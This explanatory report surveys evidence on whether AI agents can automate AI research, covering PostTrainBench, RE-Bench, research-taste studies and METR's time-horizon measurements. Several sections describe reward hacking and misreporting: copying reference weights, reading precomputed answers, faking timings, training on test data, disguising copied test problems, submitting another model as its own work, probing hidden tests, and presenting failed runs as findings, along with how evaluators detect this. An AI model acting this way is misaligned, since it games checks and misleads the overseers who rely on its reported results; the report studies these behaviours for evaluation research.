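GPT-5.6 Sol beat Qwen's official version at function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted command for another program. The comparison favours the agent, because agents in PostTrainBench optimise for one benchmark at a time, whereas Qwen's developers needed a single model that was good at many tasks. Some of the differences between agents also come from their scaffolds. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one.

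A comparable test for pretraining uses the NanoGPT speedrun, in which enthusiasts compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. In 2025, the best agents recovered 46% of the speedup that people had achieved, and they needed hints to do it.

Researchers are working to raise such scores directly. Some give agents better workflows, such as a shared memory of what earlier attempts found. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces many post-training tasks. Developers can record agents working on those tasks and train models on the records.

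### Cheating on the score

An agent that can see how a program calculates the score may find a way to raise it without doing the work. In the RE-Bench finetuning task, for example, the agent can skip the training and copy the reference model's weights, so the script finishes almost at once and the weights match perfectly.

Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that o3 eventually did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. The engineer who reran the finetuning task got the same result in all ten runs. METR also asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already worked out, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

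o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on METR's other main set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. METR suspects that this is because agents can read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. In the engineer's rerun, a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut it to three runs in ten, but it returned when the engineer presented the task as a favour for a colleague. METR knows of only one human tester who cheated in this way, even though the testers earned more for higher scores.

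Agents in PostTrainBench cheated too. Several trained their models on the test questions. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's official model as its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 once copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

The AI judge that checked for violations flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, more than any other agent. Because Opus 4.6 also scored highest, Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking. Their results only weakly support this, because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations.

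Testers handle cheating in different ways. METR looks closely at suspiciously high scores, uses another model to search the records for cheating, and has people review what turns up. When it compared the first two methods on one set of runs, each missed cheating that the other caught. METR excludes successful cheating attempts from its results. PostTrainBench gives a flagged run the raw model's score, as if the agent had achieved nothing.

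Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the ability of an agent that could have done the task honestly. Excluding cheating runs works if enough honest runs remain, but an agent that cheats every time leaves no runs to score. Undetected cheating makes an agent look better than it is.

### What these tests leave out

The tests all have a clear goal, feedback within hours, and a score that needs no human judge. They cover Build well and include small versions of Run, but no agent has to keep thousands of chips working through a training run that lasts months. CORE-Bench includes a little of Analyze, since the agent has to find results in a program's output. PostTrainBench includes some Design, because the agent picks its own training method. None tests Communicate in any depth, and none tests Decide, because the evaluator has already chosen the problem.

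Even the engineering in RE-Bench is simpler than at an AI company. Its tasks are self-contained and don't require an agent to understand a large codebase, according to *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the news site Transformer. In the article, METR's Charles Foster calls the benchmark "an early warning sign" and says there is a big gap between it and real AI research. METR deliberately makes its tasks easier than automating AI research, so a model that fails them despite good elicitation probably can't automate the research. A model that passes them might not be able to either.

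High scores may also overstate how good AI is at research in general. METR thinks its tests probably resemble the reinforcement-learning environments in which companies train models to get high scores. If so, AI will tend to improve faster on these tests than on work that nobody knows how to grade automatically. In open-ended research, the agent isn't given a goal and a scoring script. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

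## Can AI choose research questions and judge results?

In InnovationEval, agents had a goal but had to find their own method. Owen reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training an existing model. Their methods were compared with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's own contribution achieved at most 15% of that technique's gains, and Fable's method brought no gain. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Fable wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

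A lack of ideas doesn't fully explain these results. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still failed to match its result, so carrying out a good idea was also hard. Testing whether an AI system can pick the research question is harder than running InnovationEval, which had a human result for comparison.

### Why research taste is hard to test

No program can measure whether a research question was worth asking, though one can time a training script in minutes. Researchers may need months of work to find out, and they learn only about the project they did, not what the rejected projects would have found.

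Asking experts is quicker but unreliable. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. Experts also disagree with each other. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human peer review is inconsistent. It also cites evidence that AI judges differ from experts about novelty and rate unsound ideas as sound.

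Evaluators therefore look for narrower things that they can measure, such as whether a researcher's next step is a good one.

### Choosing the next step

To test this, Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which one of its researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher followed a direction that temporarily took the session off course.

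Several Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a further 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher's work consisted only of these two kinds of moment. A model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest would win more than half overall only if at least 68% of the researcher's moves were detours.

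Anthropic used the second set to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude, and the low score is reassuring. Hindsight is a more serious problem. The judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice, which was bad at each detour and good at the strong moments. Nobody had tried the model's alternatives to the detours. Hindsight therefore probably raised the 64% and lowered the 20%.

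The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since hindsight should have helped both models. But with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a fairer comparison on eight AI research tasks by having people and models choose experiments under the same conditions, and then running those experiments. The model or human expert could only describe experiments in words, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone, which separated judgement from programming skill. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

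They measured judgement by how much computing power it saves. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

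This is strong evidence that AI can now design experiments about as well as skilled people when the problem is fixed and the score is clear. Final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, and show no sign of accelerating. Recent models have mainly learned to reach good results with less computing power.

The clear score also matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Researchers at AI companies often have no such score and must build their own measure of progress.

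### A whole project on a problem that people chose

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem from start to finish. The problem was how people can supervise AI systems smarter than they are, which they may one day have to do. Researchers study this by using a small, weak model to train a larger one. The small model makes mistakes, and the aim is for the larger model to perform better than the small one.

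The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that recovers 23% of the gap scores 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% scores 79.4%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. They recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own methods, designed every experiment and shared their findings on a forum.

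The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program without limit, and they sometimes gamed it, though Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

Their methods also worked less well in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

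People also made the most important choices. They picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective score, and they designed the scoring. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers did.

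Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. That depends on quick experiments, and each training run here took less than two hours. Even so, people supplied some of the variety that made the search work.

### Judging what a result means

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. The October edition of these tests gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders score each piece of work against a list of what Epoch expects from an employee, and handing the task over to AI would be acceptable only if the work scored 100%.

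*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always look hard.

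Hong found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In one experiment from the October edition, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

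Agents made similar mistakes in a much larger trial. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. At one point, the agents plotted thousands of errors caused by server request limits as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. The agents were good at checking whether reported numbers matched the underlying files, but they had more trouble working out what the numbers meant.

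In TasteVal, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Repeating runs is a basic precaution that a company could add to an agent's instructions, but instructions for noticing that a surprising result comes from a broken setup are harder to write.

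### Choosing the question

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments and ranked them by how much they were worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and AI auditors judged the results.

The auditors rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, so the agents had plenty of reasonable ideas. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. Only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction.

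Zhong and colleagues compared AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to do. Their agents could read papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched papers published in 2026, using how closely those papers matched each other as a baseline. The proposals reached 18% of the baseline. They often covered the same topics as the human researchers' work, but rarely took the same concrete approach.

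A brilliant proposal would score badly on this test if no human had thought of it. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst. A stronger objection is that human researchers could react to developments during 2026, while the agents could not. The six models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best available models might do better.

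The agents in Maier's account rarely produced new concepts either. Among 125 of their studies on how models can keep learning without losing old skills, 20% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers on the same subject. Major conferences, which select for novelty, had accepted all of the human papers, so a comparison with ordinary human work would probably show a smaller gap.

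An agent's choice of question can also depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let agents choose their own questions over 13 development runs. In one run, the instructions set the field as computer science, and 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about topics like storage and caching. It seemed to have taken these topics from the limits on its own computer. For the next run, Fujimura removed the field and added a hint about societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates were about societal problems. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment.

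AI companies don't appear to have handed these decisions to AI. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment of agents inside four frontier labs, in which METR found no evidence that any lab relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### Originality in mathematics

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make it hard to argue that AI can't be original. Mathematicians had tried for generations to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on 20 November. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

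*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Simple methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems have no faster solution. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

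Finding proofs like these requires some taste, because most of the endless possible intermediate steps lead nowhere. The proofs are therefore evidence that AI can do more than execute plans that people give it. But both problems were famous before any AI system worked on them, so mathematicians had already decided that they were worth solving. A proof is also either correct or not, and a computer can check it. Alpöge had guided the approach as well, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a remark quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

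Some AI research resembles this, such as finding a faster way to do a fixed calculation, but deciding which new kind of model to spend a year developing does not. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026), all winners of the Fields Medal, accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Choosing a good problem means judging in advance how much its solution would teach us, and these proofs don't test that.

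### Will taste stay human?

For experiment design, good evidence supports Anthropic's suggestion that taste is just another ability AI will acquire. TasteVal shows rapid improvement, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that companies may not yet be training models for this skill directly. Companies could start soon, because automated research produces suitable training data. Wen and colleagues report that their agents' logs record every failed idea, whereas scientists usually publish only what worked.

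Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, expects more of the work to remain with people. Ball wrote in early 2026 that models often "fall down altogether" at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas. A human researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power. Ball argues that while chips are scarce, dividing them among projects will involve office politics and disagreements over strategy, which seem much harder to automate than coding.

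That argument is mostly about who will make the decisions. Managers might keep control of the chips even if an AI system could allocate them better, or hand over control before it could. Ball's point about weak hypotheses concerns ability, but it predates most of the models in these tests.

There is much less evidence that models are getting better at choosing questions than at designing experiments. In IdeaTaste, the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show a decline, but the result doesn't support the view that choosing questions improves automatically as models become more capable. Anthropic accepts that today's training methods may be unable to produce this skill. If so, agents could become better than any employee at designing experiments while companies still need people to decide which problems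 to work on.

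## What does the growing length of tasks AI can finish show?

METR's time-horizon chart shows, for each leading model since 2019, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. A program can check the answers to nearly all of the tasks, so the chart mostly tracks how well AI carries out work that people have defined, and it is much weaker evidence about research taste.

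METR wanted a measure that would last longer than an ordinary benchmark, so it used the time people need for the tasks that models can finish. This puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale as a 2026 model. GPT-2 would score zero on an ordinary test hard enough for the 2026 model, and every current model would get full marks on one easy enough for GPT-2.

### How METR measures a time horizon

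METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks of very different lengths. Sixty-six were software decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven were the RE-Bench tasks, which take eight hours each.

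| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the program |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics chip, aiming for a thirtyfold speedup |

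METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Failed attempts don't affect the length, although they are common. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

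Each model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. METR marks each attempt pass or fail and reviews suspicious ones for cheating. Each task in a family of *n* similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so sixteen crosswords count as much as four unrelated tasks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

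Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the probability is one half. Each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by the same factor, exp(*b*). A computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable.

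### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two horizons determine the slope. The first is 10.3 times the second, or 3.36 doublings longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 3.36, or about 0.41 per doubling.

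The curve is shallow, so Opus 4.6's predicted chance of success falls only from about 70% on a three-hour task to about 40% on a 24-hour task.

The same formula gives a horizon for any level of reliability. At 99%, the odds are 99 to one, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.60. Dividing by 0.41 puts the 99% horizon about 11 doublings below the 50% horizon. Taken literally, this means a model that can do half of twelve-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person roughly 20 seconds or less.

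That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change only added successes, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

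Thomas Kwa, first author of the original study, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), that measuring 99% reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would pass only 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

The 80% horizon has a milder version of the same problem. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that it was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. The differences in slope behind these ratios may be mostly noise, rather than a sign that newer models are less consistent. When Barry compared ways of predicting results on unseen tasks, the best one gave every model the same slope.

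Critics disagree even about whether the 80% horizons are too long or too short. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are roughly ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Barry's alternative curves often made the horizons longer, sometimes twice as long. A company would be unwise to use the 80% horizon to decide which jobs it can hand over to AI without checking the work.

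### From seconds to hours

GPT-2 had a time horizon of a few seconds at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, reached about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting many others, for a total of 228. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had only a small effect. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, from 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, rose by 55%. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

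| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The 2019 figure stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models, which it had not tested on the new tasks. A later correction to the fitting method barely changed the 2023 figure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that figure as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

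Forecasts therefore vary greatly with the starting year. The case for one of the shorter doubling times depends on whether progress really sped up.

One reason for doubt is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between the two from data and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the fast growth in those years probably reflects the use of human time as the scale rather than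 improvement in the models.

This cannot explain the later growth, which was all above the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of an hour on the new tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours about a year later, so the horizon doubled roughly every 100 days.

The data for that year are limited, however. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress occurred. The new set has more long tasks, but METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with noticing that if METR's estimates for the long tasks are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

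### Why the doubling time is more reliable than the hours

A measurement error distorts the trend in METR's time horizons only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. If the human testers were all twice as slow as they should have been, every task would count as twice its true length and every model's horizon would be twice as long, but horizons would still take the same time to double.

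ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

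ErnestScribbler could not test the case where stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks. METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

Barry worries more that noise in METR's task lengths makes its time horizons too long. One person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an expert's estimate is usually within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest will therefore tend to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

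Even the larger cut would only slightly slow the trend. Task length grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6, doubling 7.7 times in just under three years, or once every 138 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 40% lower, task length would have doubled 6.9 times, or once every 153 days.

Other choices affect the estimates about as much. METR had been using a statistical penalty that favoured shallow curves, and when it removed the penalty in March, its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. That estimate also varies by a factor of about 1.5 between curves that fit the data reasonably well. Leaving out the public tasks, which developers could in principle have trained on, cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes.

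That last drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. On one of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted their data through early 2025 much better than a straight line did. But according to the Bayesian reanalysis, the data are not enough to tell whether growth is exponential or faster, which matters a great deal for forecasts several years ahead.

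### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for that model. No task in the revised set takes more than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but the curve could cross 50% at almost any greater length.

This shows in the confidence intervals, which METR calculates by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. Some samples leave out most of the hard tasks that the model failed, which makes its horizon appear huge. For most earlier models, the interval ran from about half to twice the estimate. For Opus 4.6, it ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

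METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned on its chart that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. So the chart cannot show whether Mythos Preview was slightly better than Opus 4.6 on long tasks or several times better.

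Cheating made the next measurement even less certain, because the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test.

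| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

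This problem affects more than one model. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Cheating therefore matters most at the longest task lengths, where METR has the fewest tasks.

On 20 November, METR published a new set of measurements that includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' abilities relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6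 months.

If that holds, the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, faster than the 2023 trend in the January revision but slower than the 2024 one. It is still hard to know how long a person would need for these longer tasks. Finding several experts who will each spend a week on the same test is slow and expensive, and some of them are likely to fail.

### What a twelve-hour horizon means at an AI company

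A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about twelve hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. METR's long tasks are hard to divide, like debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault, so a model can't reach a thousand-hour horizon by solving a thousand separate one-hour problems.

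A model with a twelve-hour horizon may also succeed consistently at some twelve-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks it always passed could delegate those with much more confidence than the 50% figure suggests.

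For AI research, the biggest adjustment is for how well people know the code. METR's testers see each project for the first time, while a company's engineers already know their code. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to a task that takes a newcomer twelve hours, an experienced employee would finish it in between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. A horizon of a working week could then correspond to a day or less of an insider's work, though the ratio is probably smaller for new projects that nobody at the company knows well either.

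Real work is also less tidy than a test. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a mistake uses up a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This gives some support for using the trend to follow AI research, as long as research is messy in the ways these tasks are. None of the original tasks required working with other people, which most months-long projects do.

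A longer horizon doesn't reduce human work in proportion. Kwa argues that if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take more of a person's time. Some jobs are not worth handing over until the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. To estimate a research speedup from horizons, one would also need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its work.

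Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some sets of tasks, length may not predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's chance of success.

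The growth rates in other fields look more alike than the lengths of tasks AI can finish. If two fields both double every four months, a hundredfold gap in task length amounts to a delay of about 27 months. Such a delay would not hold back AI research much if it affected only skills like using a mouse, but it would matter far more if it affected research judgement. METR's November update tried to test for a delay in research judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and found none useful. In another test, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

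## What do combined benchmark scores and training loss show?

METR's chart became imprecise once models could complete its longest tasks, and most benchmarks become too easy sooner. To track progress over a longer period, researchers can combine many benchmarks into one scale or use pretraining loss, which requires no test questions. In 2026, the two methods produced conflicting results about whether OpenAI's progress had suddenly sped up.

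### One scale from many benchmarks

No single benchmark suits both GPT-2 and today's models, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked many of them. Their method resembles item response theory, which is used to compare people who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

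A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, so scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of ability. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it, while the difficulties here come from the models' scores.

Suppose three models take two tests, except that model C skips the easy one.

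| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

Any scale needs a starting point and a unit, so we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Model A's score of 50% then gives it an ability of 0, and B's 88% gives it an ability of 2. Their scores on the hard test imply that it has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1, which puts C's ability at 4.

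C is as far above B as B is above A. On the hard test alone, though, scores rise by 22 percentage points and then by 46, which might suggest that progress sped up. On the easy test, C would have scored about 98%, so the gains would be 38 points and then 10, and progress would seem to have slowed.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation used no information about release dates or computing power, but the estimated ability of the best models still rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

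### What a point on the index means

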